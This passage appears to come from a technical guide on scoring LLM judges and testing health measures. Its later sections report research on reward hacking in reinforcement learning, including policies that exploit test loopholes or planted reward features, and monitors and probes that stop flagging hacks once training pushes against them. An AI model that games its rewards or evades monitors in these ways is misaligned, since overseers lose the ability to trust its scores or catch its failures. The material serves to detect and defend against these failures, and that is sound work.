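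The OECD also describes a non-compensatory approach, which compares candidates component by component and keeps only their order. This prevents a large lead in one component from hiding losses in the others. But it produces a ranking rather than an absolute score, so a team with only one judge can't use it to detect that the judge has become worse.

### The judge profile score

Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, compared three ordinary language models with three diffusion models, which can fill in many words of an answer at once. They gave each judge one overall score, the geometric mean of three components:

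judge profile score = (accuracy × precision × robustness)^(1/3).

Accuracy is a weighted kappa that compares the judge with five human annotators on 120 pairs of answers, with negative values set to zero. Precision is how consistently the judge repeats its verdicts on unchanged pairs. Robustness is how often the judge responds correctly to a manipulation, averaged over nine biases. For eight of them, the correct response is to keep the verdict, for example when the prompt includes a claim that 90% of people prefer the other answer. For the ninth, the manipulation adds a logical error to the better answer, and the judge should change its verdict.

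The first four columns of numbers below come from the paper, with standard errors in brackets. The last three combine the same components differently.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Robustness | Profile score | Arithmetic mean | Arithmetic mean, accuracy ÷ 0.341 | Geometric mean, all floors at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 0.32 | 0.969 | 0.879 | 0.65 (0.03) | 0.723 | 0.929 | 0.61 |
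| Gemma 4 26B | 0.30 | 0.955 | 0.877 | 0.63 (0.04) | 0.711 | 0.904 | 0.59 |
| Mercury 2 | 0.27 | 0.931 | 0.868 | 0.60 (0.04) | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.57 (0.03) | 0.616 | 0.810 | 0.45 |
| LLaDA 2.1 flash | 0.22 | 0.910 | 0.852 | 0.56 (0.04) | 0.661 | 0.802 | 0.50 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.21 | 0.901 | 0.840 | 0.54 (0.05) | 0.650 | 0.786 | 0.49 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is among the most accurate judges but the least precise and least robust. It ranks just above LLaDA on the profile score but falls to last place with an arithmetic mean, because accuracy values are much lower than those of the other two components. Haiku's 0.08 lead in accuracy therefore counts for less than its deficits of about 0.10 and 0.11.

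A good argument for rescaling accuracy first is that the annotators agreed with one another only moderately, at an average of 0.341, so an accuracy of 0.30 is close to human level. Dividing accuracy by 0.341 before taking the arithmetic mean puts Haiku back ahead, by 0.810 to 0.802. This division can't change the order under a geometric mean, because it multiplies every judge's score by the same factor.

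However, moving the floors can change the ranking. Precision and robustness have a floor of 0.5, and accuracy has a floor of 0. If all three have a floor of 0, Haiku comes last again, even with the geometric mean. None of these choices is obviously wrong.

Casu and colleagues tested their equal weights by drawing 2,000 random sets of weights. They concluded that the ranking was robust because the same three judges came first, second and third in 80% of the draws. That conclusion is fair for the top three, which also keep their order in every version in the table. But with random weights of this kind, Haiku would finish ahead of LLaDA only about half the time. The test also left the scales and the combining rule unchanged.

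A simpler reason to ignore the order of these two judges is that their scores differ by only 0.01, while each score has a standard error of 0.03 or 0.04.

Casu and colleagues designed the score to rank judges and choose between them, and it would be poor at detecting degradation in a single judge. A 25% fall in any one component lowers the score by only 9%, and the score doesn't show which component fell. If a team measured DiffusionGemma every month on new items with the same standard error, the score would have to drop by about 0.08 before the team could distinguish the change from noise. If only accuracy changed, it would have to fall by a third, from 0.32 to 0.21, to cause that drop. A team that tracked accuracy directly could at least see where the problem was.

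### Double counting

Precision and robustness are almost the same measure across these six judges, with a correlation of 0.98, or 0.96 without Haiku. This is partly because of how they are defined. A judge that often changes its verdict on an unchanged pair will also often change it after a manipulation, which counts as a robustness failure for most of the biases. Equal weights therefore base about two thirds of the score on how steady a judge's verdicts are. If precision and robustness shared half the weight and accuracy had the other half, Haiku's lead over LLaDA would grow from 0.01 to 0.04.

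This kind of overlap can be hard to notice when the measures have different names. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) sorted nine measures of language model behaviour into groups and placed five of them under instability. These measure how much outputs change with paraphrasing, an assigned role, a longer conversation, another language or a different style of reasoning. Suppose a team has five such stability scores, all 0.95, and an agreement score of 0.30. Averaging all six gives a composite of 0.84. If the team first averages the five into one stability score, then averages that with the agreement score, the composite is 0.63.

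The usual remedy is to drop or down-weight components that correlate strongly, but the OECD warns against doing this automatically. In one index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms that used the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they could still have measured different things. In monitoring, two measures may also move together while the judge works well and separate only when it fails, as proxy and reference scores do under exploitation. A team that dropped one as redundant would miss the failure.

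### Weights set by hand, and dilution

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index for teams of AI agents. The index has 12 components, three in each of four groups, and each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. Rath chooses the group weights without deriving them from data. The same method could be used to build an index for judges.

| Group | Weight | Weight of each component | Index if the whole group falls from 1 to 0 |
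|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.70 |
| Tool use | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.75 |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.75 |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.80 |

The index is the weighted arithmetic mean over a rolling window of 50 interactions. An alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

No single component can set off this alarm from a perfect start, because the largest possible fall is 0.10. Even a complete collapse in coordination only lowers the index to 0.75, which is not below the threshold. This dilution gets worse as a team adds components. A geometric mean doesn't help much unless a component gets close to zero. With 12 equally weighted components, halving one of them lowers the arithmetic mean from 1 to 0.96 and the geometric mean to 0.94.

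The weights also conflict with Rath's own account of what matters. Rath calls the rate at which people have to step in and correct the agents "the ultimate drift indicator", but gives it a weight of 0.067, the same as the stability of output length. All the evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows, so it is unknown whether these weights or the threshold would suit real agents.

Equal weights would not have avoided the problem. The OECD points out that they are also a choice, and that weighting individual components equally gives the most weight to whichever group has the most components. It also notes that people usually pick weights to express importance, but in an arithmetic or geometric mean, weights determine how much of a gain in one component offsets a loss in another. A weight of 0.10 for one component and 0.067 for another means that the team would accept a loss of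 0.10 in the second for a gain of 0.067 in the first, which few teams would choose deliberately.

### Users with different costs

Sometimes a team can derive the rate of exchange from costs. A judge that screens replies makes two kinds of error. It passes replies that should fail (false passes), and it fails replies that are acceptable (false failures). If a share q of replies is truly bad, the average cost per reply is

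q × (1 − TPR) × cost of a false pass + (1 − q) × FPR × cost of a false failure.

The two judges in the earlier example scored 1,000 replies, 83 of them violations. Judge A had 20 false passes and 133 false failures, while judge B had 36 and 69. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each false failure. A false pass might take an hour to correct at a bank that gives regulated advice, but ten minutes at a shop that answers questions about opening hours.

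| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Bank: total cost in minutes | 1,865 | 2,505 |
| Shop: total cost in minutes | 865 | 705 |

The bank should use judge A and the shop judge B. Judge A is better whenever a false pass costs more than four times as much as a false failure. Youden's J ranks judge A first for both users because it doesn't account for costs.

The same calculation gives each user's weights for a composite of the two rates. The bank should put 52% of the weight on the share of violations caught and 48% on the share of acceptable replies passed, while the shop should use 15% and 85%. The weights also depend on how common violations are, so users need to update them when q changes. A vendor that publishes one composite for all its customers has chosen a cost ratio for them, and publishing both rates would serve them better.

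### One number or several pass marks

The OECD describes a long-running dispute over combining indicators into one score. Supporters think that a summary figure can capture something real and that it attracts attention. Opponents would choose a good set of indicators and stop there, without combining them, because they regard the weights as arbitrary.

Combining a judge's measures into one score is most useful when a team has to choose between judges. Haiku is more accurate than LLaDA but less steady, so their separate scores don't settle which to use. Fixing a formula in advance settles the choice and keeps the team from deciding afterwards that the most flattering measure mattered most.

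Averaging can also reveal a decline that is too small to see in any one component. Suppose ten components each vary from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of one another. If all ten fall by 0.04, each moves by less than one standard deviation, but their average falls by about 2.5 of its own standard deviations. If only one component falls, by 0.15, that component moves by three standard deviations, but the average moves by less than one. A composite is therefore better than separate charts at detecting a small decline across many components, but worse at detecting a large decline in one.

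Sharp failures are common among the cases in earlier sections, such as the Mistral judge that gave nearly every proposal the same score. Different failures also need different remedies, and a single number doesn't show whether a team should recalibrate, rescore or withhold a new judge, the three actions in the audit by Zhang and Yang.

The alternative to a single score is a profile, which reports each component separately with its own pass mark. Yang and colleagues compare Qwen3 and MiniMax judges and treat reliability as four separate properties: valid judgments, resistance to bias, errors that are independent of other judges' errors, and a record that others can check. An accurate judge still fails on the last property if its first-round verdicts are unreadable.

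Pass marks can also be applied in sequence, as in the two-phase diagnosis by Choi and colleagues. If the comparison with people comes last, judges that are too noisy to use can be rejected without human labels, and good consistency can't make up for poor agreement with people. But as Zhu warns, whether a judge passes has to depend on the judge and not on the replies in the sample.

Using several pass marks also raises the chance of a false alarm, just as repeating a test does. The team therefore needs stronger evidence before failing a judge on any one measure, which makes real failures harder to detect. A workable compromise is to keep pass marks only for the few failures that would make the judge unusable, and to use a composite score only to compare the judges that pass.

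### Gates that withhold a result

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents one of the most detailed systems of this kind. It estimates how good several policies are from a cheap judge's scores and a small number of trusted labels. It first fits a curve that converts judge scores into expected labels. In its simplest form, the curve never falls as the judge's score rises. A series of checks, or gates, then determines which conclusions the team may report. The table omits two gates that concern technical details of particular estimators.

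| Gate | Default pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (only when reusing old replies) | Effective sample size at least 30%, coverage at least 70%, and two further checks | Generate fresh replies |
| Judge | Converted scores match the labels across the range, with no lasting drift alarm | Collect newer or more labels |
| Identification | At most 5% of judge scores outside the labelled range, or a curve that is not flat at its ends | Report rankings and bounds, but no level |
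| Multiplicity | Correction for multiple tests when comparing more than five policies | Report adjusted p-values |

A separate audit checks whether the curve still works for each policy. The team collects 50 to 200 trusted labels on that policy's replies and tests whether the average of

trusted label − converted judge score

is zero. If it isn't, the team either refits the curve with labels from that policy or declines to state a level.

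Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five policies. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, supplied the trusted labels, so the results show agreement with a stronger model rather than with people. Three policies passed the audit. A fourth, which had instructions to confuse and mislead users, failed because its converted scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Those scores still correctly ranked it last, so they were usable for ranking the policy but not for estimating its absolute score.

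The evidence supports keeping ranks and levels separate. Raw judge scores put 90.9% of policy pairs in the right order, and conversion raised this only to 94.4%. The difference was much larger for levels. The 95% intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value in 50 runs, while the best method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time. A single score combining ranking accuracy and interval coverage would obscure two results that call for different decisions.

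The overlap gate shows how an average can hide a failure. Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate new policies by reweighting replies that an old policy had written. Effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread, and coverage is the share of old replies that resemble the new policy's typical ones. For a policy that used a larger model, they raised the effective sample size from under 1% to 82%, but coverage was only 19%. The two measures average 51%, just above the 50% average of their pass marks, so the policy would pass on the average. With separate gates, it correctly fails on coverage. Across the policies, this reweighting method ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

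The audit can miss large errors in opposite directions, because they can average to zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the test within each tenth of the score range when more certainty is needed. They also recommend separate tests for subgroups of users where fairness is a concern.

### Scores beyond the labelled range

The identification gate exists because the curve has no data behind it outside the labelled set's range of scores. Suppose the bank's labelled replies have judge grades from 4 to 9, and those graded 9 have an average quality of 0.80. The judge then gives a 10 to a fifth of the new assistant's replies. The curve assigns these replies 0.80, the same as the 9s. If they are in fact perfect, the assistant's overall estimate is 0.04 too low. If the assistant has learned to exploit the judge and their true quality is 0.20, the estimate is 0.12 too high. When quality runs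 from 0 to 1, the error from such replies can't exceed their share of the total, which is the reason for the 5% limit.

The gate has a loophole, however, because it withholds the level only if more than 5% of scores are out of range and the curve is also flat at its ends. A curve that is still rising at a grade of 9 passes even if 20% of grades are above 9, although the team has no labels there either. Because the pass mark joins the two conditions with "or", passing one makes up for failing the other, as it can in an average.

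Even after declining to report a quality level, it can be unsafe to report a ranking. Suppose the new assistant's estimated quality is 0.70 and the old one's is 0.66. The new one appears better, but if its 10s include exploited replies, its true quality could be 0.58. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that errors specific to one policy can reverse a ranking, and their remedy is an audit. The bank should therefore have people grade some of the replies that earned a 10 before it relies on either the level or the ranking.

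## Testing whether a health measure works

Before the bank lets a health measure block a release or stop a training run, it needs evidence that the measure raises an alarm when there is a real failure and not when nothing is wrong. The bank's record of past alarms is poor evidence. After an alarm, people search the replies for a problem and often find one, but they search less carefully on days without an alarm, so missed failures rarely enter the record.

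A fair test needs:

- failures whose existence and onset the team knows from some source other than the measure;
- healthy runs, for counting false alarms;
- runs or evaluators that the team did not use to design or tune the measure.

If the bank defined the start of exploitation as the day the regret gap passed 1, an alarm set at a regret gap of 1 would catch every failure without delay, even if the replies never got worse. Leaving out healthy runs is just as misleading, because an alarm that goes off every day also catches every failure. The held-out data should consist of whole runs, because a random split of checkpoints, like the one behind Abahana's early-warning model, tests a measure on near-copies of the data used to develop it.

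### Detection statistics

| Statistic | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of failing checkpoints that set off the alarm |
| False alarm rate | Share of healthy checkpoints that set off the alarm |
| Precision | Share of alarms that come from failing checkpoints |
| Detection delay | Time from onset to the first alarm after it |
| ROC-AUC | Chance that a random failing checkpoint gets a worse reading than a random healthy one |

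Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and 2% of checkpoints are failing. For 10,000 checkpoints, the expected counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Healthy | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. If the team had tested the same alarm on equal numbers of failing and healthy checkpoints, 95% of its alarms would have been correct. To make half the alarms correct when 2% of checkpoints fail, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate to 1.8% without losing sensitivity.

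Acting only on two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If errors at successive checkpoints were independent, sensitivity would fall to 81% and the false alarm rate to 0.25%, and about 87% of the double alarms would be correct. The real gain is usually smaller because the cause of the first false alarm, such as a batch of unusual prompts, may still be present at the next checkpoint.

ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how common failures are or on the alarm threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing measures, but a team can't use it to predict how many alarms will be wrong.

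An average delay can mislead if it leaves out the failures that an alarm missed. Suppose one alarm detects all ten failures in a test after an average of 50 steps, and another detects only the four most sudden ones, after an average of 10 steps. The second has the shorter average delay even though it misses six failures. Researchers also have to decide in advance how long before a failure an alarm can come and still count as a warning. Otherwise, any false alarm in a run that later fails could be counted as an early warning.

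The number of runs limits what a test can establish. If an alarm never goes off in 20 healthy runs, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 healthy runs with no false alarms.

### Six runs with a planted failure

Researchers can plant a failure by building a known flaw into an evaluator and training a policy against it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and to answer medical questions, with the reward

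clean judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the reply has the planted feature, otherwise 0).

The clean judge scores each reply against a rubric, and a second judge looks for the feature. The four features were particular words, polite closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. Each feature was tested in one run on each task, and the policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the policy produced the feature too rarely to learn that it earned a bonus.

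On the instruction task, exploiting a planted feature lowered policies' scores on a separate test. A policy trained without a planted feature scored 33.3, while the three that exploited one scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On the medical task, the policy trained without one scored 47.4, and the three that exploited one scored between 36.1 and 44.4. Two of those three still scored above the untrained model's 42.8, so exploitation reduced their improvement but did not eliminate it.

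Wang and colleagues dated the onset of each failure using two signals, both smoothed over five training steps. The first was the average gap between the full reward and the clean score, and the second was the share of top-scoring replies that contained the feature, according to fixed text-matching rules. They paired each of three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 pairs, the candidate onset was the first step at which both signals reached their thresholds. They took the most frequent candidate as the reference onset and used the earliest and latest to form an interval around it.

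This rule identifies when the feature spreads, which may be before or after quality stops improving. The clean score cancels out of the gap, leaving 0.5 times the share of replies with the feature, so a gap of 0.10 means 20% of replies have it. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an operational reference, not ground truth. Testing the gap between proxy and reference scores against these onsets would also be circular, because that gap helps to define them.

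The detectors in the study had no access to the clean scores or the bonus. The main one, RHDA, is an LLM agent that reads the training log, compares early and late replies, and proposes a shortcut. It then measures how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it spread. Claude Code, a general coding agent, received the same log. A fixed monitor examined three replies, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

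| Run | Reference onset (interval) | RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | Claude Code with Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Medical, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | missed |
| Medical, closing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | missed |
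| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | missed |
| Total distance from onset | – | 120 | 274 | 217 in three runs |
| Total distance from interval | – | 11 | 224 | 172 in three runs |

RHDA was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of its total error comes from the format run, where its estimated onset was 82 steps from the reference onset but well inside a 142-step interval. The fixed monitor's total error of 217 is lower than Claude Code's 274 only because it leaves out three runs that the monitor missed. A version of the fixed monitor that also had access to the rewards missed the same three runs.

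Part of RHDA's advantage may come from processing about 16 times as much text per run as the fixed monitor. If 20% of replies contain a shortcut, a sample of three has a 51% chance of containing none. The fixed monitor's answers also varied widely between repeated trials, with a typical standard deviation of about 160 steps, compared with 8 for RHDA.

These distances don't measure detection delay, because all the detectors worked on complete logs. RHDA could therefore find the shortcut at its most obvious, near the end of training, and trace it back, whereas a live alarm can use only what has been logged so far.

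The test also can't measure a false alarm rate, because all six runs it used contained exploitation. Wang and colleagues could have used the two other runs, which had no exploitation, as healthy controls, but did not. Even if a detector had raised no alarms in those two runs, its false alarm rate per run could still have been as high as 78%.

A detector can also date a problem correctly but misidentify its cause. A second version of RHDA, built on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, dated the problem in the medical self-praise run to within one step of the reference but attributed it to a formatting template. A team that relied on this diagnosis would have repaired the wrong part of its judge.

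To check whether people could see the shortcuts, five of the researchers labelled 120 replies without knowing which training step each came from. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90), which supports the idea that the shortcuts were recognisable. But agreement about individual replies doesn't establish that the reference dates are correct.

One advantage of planted failures is that researchers can adjust their difficulty. In the medical run with planted words, bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 led to onset at steps 133, 91 and 70, respectively. Features that tended to appear in good replies early in training also spread sooner than features that tended to appear in bad ones. A test that plants only large, easily found bonuses therefore provides little evidence about slow failures.

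### Failures that arise during ordinary training

A natural failure is more realistic, but someone first has to discover it and work out when it began. *SimHack* (2026) makes this easier by using a task where software can check for hacking. Its dataset contains the policy's outputs, rewards and detected hacking at every step of 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems.

The onset of hacking depended on the training recipe, the policy's initial tendency to hack, and chance. One run per setting, as in the planted experiment, therefore can't show how consistently a detector performs. *SimHack* also includes a simulator that forecasts the distribution of onset times for a recipe without running it, and its forecasts were more accurate than those based on five real runs. An early-warning measure should add information to such a forecast. Without this baseline, a reading that simply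 rises with every training step could appear to predict hacking.

Natural failures are labelled as failures only if a detector or a person recognises them, and missed failures count as healthy. The tests of the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, for example, relied on GPT-4 to label three conspicuous symptoms. If a new measure caught a subtler failure, the detection would count as a false alarm.

### Perturbation tests

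A perturbation test changes a reply in a way that should not affect its quality and checks whether the score moves. It needs no training run, and the team chooses when the perturbations begin.

Suppose the bank adds a long apology to 200 ordinary replies. Human graders find them no better than before, but the judge's grades rise by 0.8 points on average. To estimate how widespread this problem must become before an alarm detects it, the bank can mix altered replies into a healthy stream, starting on a chosen day, and increase their share until the alarm goes off. If 10% of the replies are altered, the average gap between judge and human grades rises by 0.08. An alarm set to go off at a rise of 0.15 usually won't do so until the share reaches about 19%.

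The test needs graders because an alteration that seems irrelevant may change the quality of a reply. For example, an apology can improve a reply to an angry customer, and the judge is then right to raise the grade. The test also covers only alterations that people have thought of, so it can miss untried combinations that a policy finds during training.

Evaluator stress tests, a method from Shihab, Akter and Sharma, use perturbations to detect exploitation. According to Wang and colleagues, the work covers both language models trained with DPO and settings without language models. Results from the two should be kept separate. In a simple simulated environment, software can often record whether an agent reached its goal, but with language models, people have to decide whether an altered reply is as good as the original. Success with DPO is also limited evidence about reinforcement learning,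 where the policy keeps searching for new errors.

| Kind of test | What the team knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted failure | The flaw, and roughly when exploitation spread | Real flaws may be subtler and overlap |
| Natural failure | Only what people or detectors have found | Undiscovered failures count as healthy |
| Perturbation | Which replies it altered, and when | No policy has searched for the weakness |

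### Choosing the best-looking checkpoint

Even a measure that passes these tests becomes less trustworthy when a team uses it to choose among checkpoints. Suppose the true quality of 20 checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1. The team measures each checkpoint once, with independent noise that also has a standard deviation of 1, and picks the one with the best reading.

The readings have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. If quality and noise are normally distributed, the highest of 20 readings is on average 1.87 of these standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 units. But half of the variance is noise, so on average only half of the lead is real:

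expected true lead = apparent lead × quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance).

The chosen checkpoint therefore looks 2.64 units better than average but is really about 1.32 units better. Choosing was still worthwhile, since a checkpoint picked at random would, on average, have no lead at all. But reporting 2.64 as the result would overstate the chosen checkpoint's lead.

| Checkpoints | Readings per checkpoint | Apparent lead | True lead |
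|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 4, averaged | 2.09 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Testing more checkpoints finds a better one but exaggerates its measured lead more. Averaging repeated readings improves the choice and reduces the exaggeration. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again, with new noise, gives an unbiased estimate of its quality.

Fresh readings from the same judge can't correct an error that the policy exploits. For that, the bank needs human grades or a judge that doesn't share the error.

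Selection bias also affects the choice of a health measure. A team that tries 20 measures on six past runs and keeps the best should expect it to do worse on the seventh. The team should settle on the measure and its threshold before testing them on new runs.

### Training against the measure

Using a measure as a training penalty is a much stronger form of selection. If the policy earns less reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, it can stop the bad behaviour or continue it in a way the monitor misses, and the monitor's reading falls in either case. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked when used in training.

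*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested a monitor both passively and as part of training. The monitor uses representational effective theory (RET), which compresses a language model's activations into a short vector whose current value helps predict its next one. One entry of the vector gives each token a hacking score from 0 to 1.

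The policy, GPT-OSS-20B, trained on programming problems whose test software had known loopholes. It rarely exploited these loopholes at first, but did so often after 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu prepared the monitor before this training, using activations from the original model as it read examples of hacking and honest work written by another language model. They then froze the monitor and ran it on 553 responses from the trained model.

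The monitor flagged all 278 responses labelled as hacking and 14 of the 275 others. Its ROC-AUC for individual tokens was 0.995. This is strong evidence that a monitor can recognise a failure it has seen only in invented examples. But its precision of 95% depends on about half of the test responses being hacks. If only 2% of responses were hacks and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 29%. Another model found hacking-related reasoning in ten of the false alarms. If those ten were really hacks, precision at the 2% rate would be just under 60%.

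The test was not fully independent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that they chose the rule for flagging a whole response partly after looking at outputs from the updated model. This could have improved the response-level results but not the ROC-AUC, which uses no threshold.

They then repeated the training from the original model and used the frozen monitor in two ways. With **reward shaping**, flagged tokens reduced the reward, and heavily flagged responses lost their bonus for passing the tests. With a **direct penalty**, the monitor's score was part of the training loss, so each update could adjust the model's activations specifically to lower it. Every version had three runs of 720 steps.

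| Use of the RET monitor | Hacking during training | Supplied hacking responses flagged at step 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Near zero in all three runs | Nearly all |
| Direct penalty, standard output | Low for about 300 steps, then returned in all three | None |
| Direct penalty, linear output | Near zero in two runs, returned in one | None |

The supplied responses in the last column are the original 278 hacks, which the researchers fed through each newly trained model. After a direct penalty, the monitor flagged none of them, including in the two runs where hacking stayed rare. The absence of flags therefore did not show which runs were healthy.

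The standard monitor could still rank tokens, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992 to 0.993. If training lowers the scores of hacking tokens from 0.9 to 0.3 and those of honest tokens from 0.1 to 0.01, the ranking is unchanged, but an alarm threshold of 0.7 no longer catches anything. A lower threshold might restore the alarms, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this. A team should check both the ranking and the number of alarms at the threshold it uses.

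Reward shaping gave better results and also increased the share of new problems that the model solved honestly. A much simpler linear probe worked about as well for shaping, so the experiment doesn't show that training needs the more elaborate monitor.

### Old examples and new failures

The replay after reward shaping shows that the frozen monitor still recognised hacks written by an earlier model. It doesn't test whether the monitor would catch hacks by the newly trained models, because the 278 old examples include none of their outputs. Those models were trained to avoid whatever the monitor flagged, so any hacks they still produced would probably be of kinds it tends to miss. An anchor set has the same limitation.

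The low hacking rate is separate evidence, because the researchers counted hacks with fixed rules rather than with the monitor. But those rules check for known exploits. In a related experiment, the researchers used the monitor to steer the updated model's activations away from hacking while the model wrote its answers. The rules found no hacking at the stronger settings, but another language model found an answer that returned predetermined outputs and still passed the recorded tests. A direct test would require people to examine new responses from the trained models, including ones that both the monitor and the rules passed. If hacking is actually rare, finding enough examples to estimate sensitivity would take a very large sample.

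Monitors can also lose their ability to rank examples. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports an experiment in which a probe's ROC-AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates when training could adjust activations through a probe. A newly fitted probe reached 0.84 to 0.86, so the information was still in the activations, but the original probe no longer read it correctly. Moving the old probe to another affected layer did not solve the problem.

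*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar recovery. New probes fitted to each trained model separated harmful from benign examples almost as well as a probe on the original model did, although some later layers became harder to probe when the training probe was retrained during training. This is encouraging for teams that can refit their monitors, but refitting requires labelled examples of the failure. The main test examples also came from the same distribution as the data used to fit the probes, and a policy that has learned a new kind of failure may produce outputs unlike those examples.

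Keeping one measure out of training is a common precaution that helps but doesn't guarantee the measure stays accurate. The forum post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes preliminary experiments in which training against an LLM monitor sometimes degraded a separate deception probe, and training against the probe sometimes degraded the monitor. So if the bank trains its assistant against one monitor and watches it with another, it should retest the second monitor after training, on known failures and on a fresh sample of human-graded replies.
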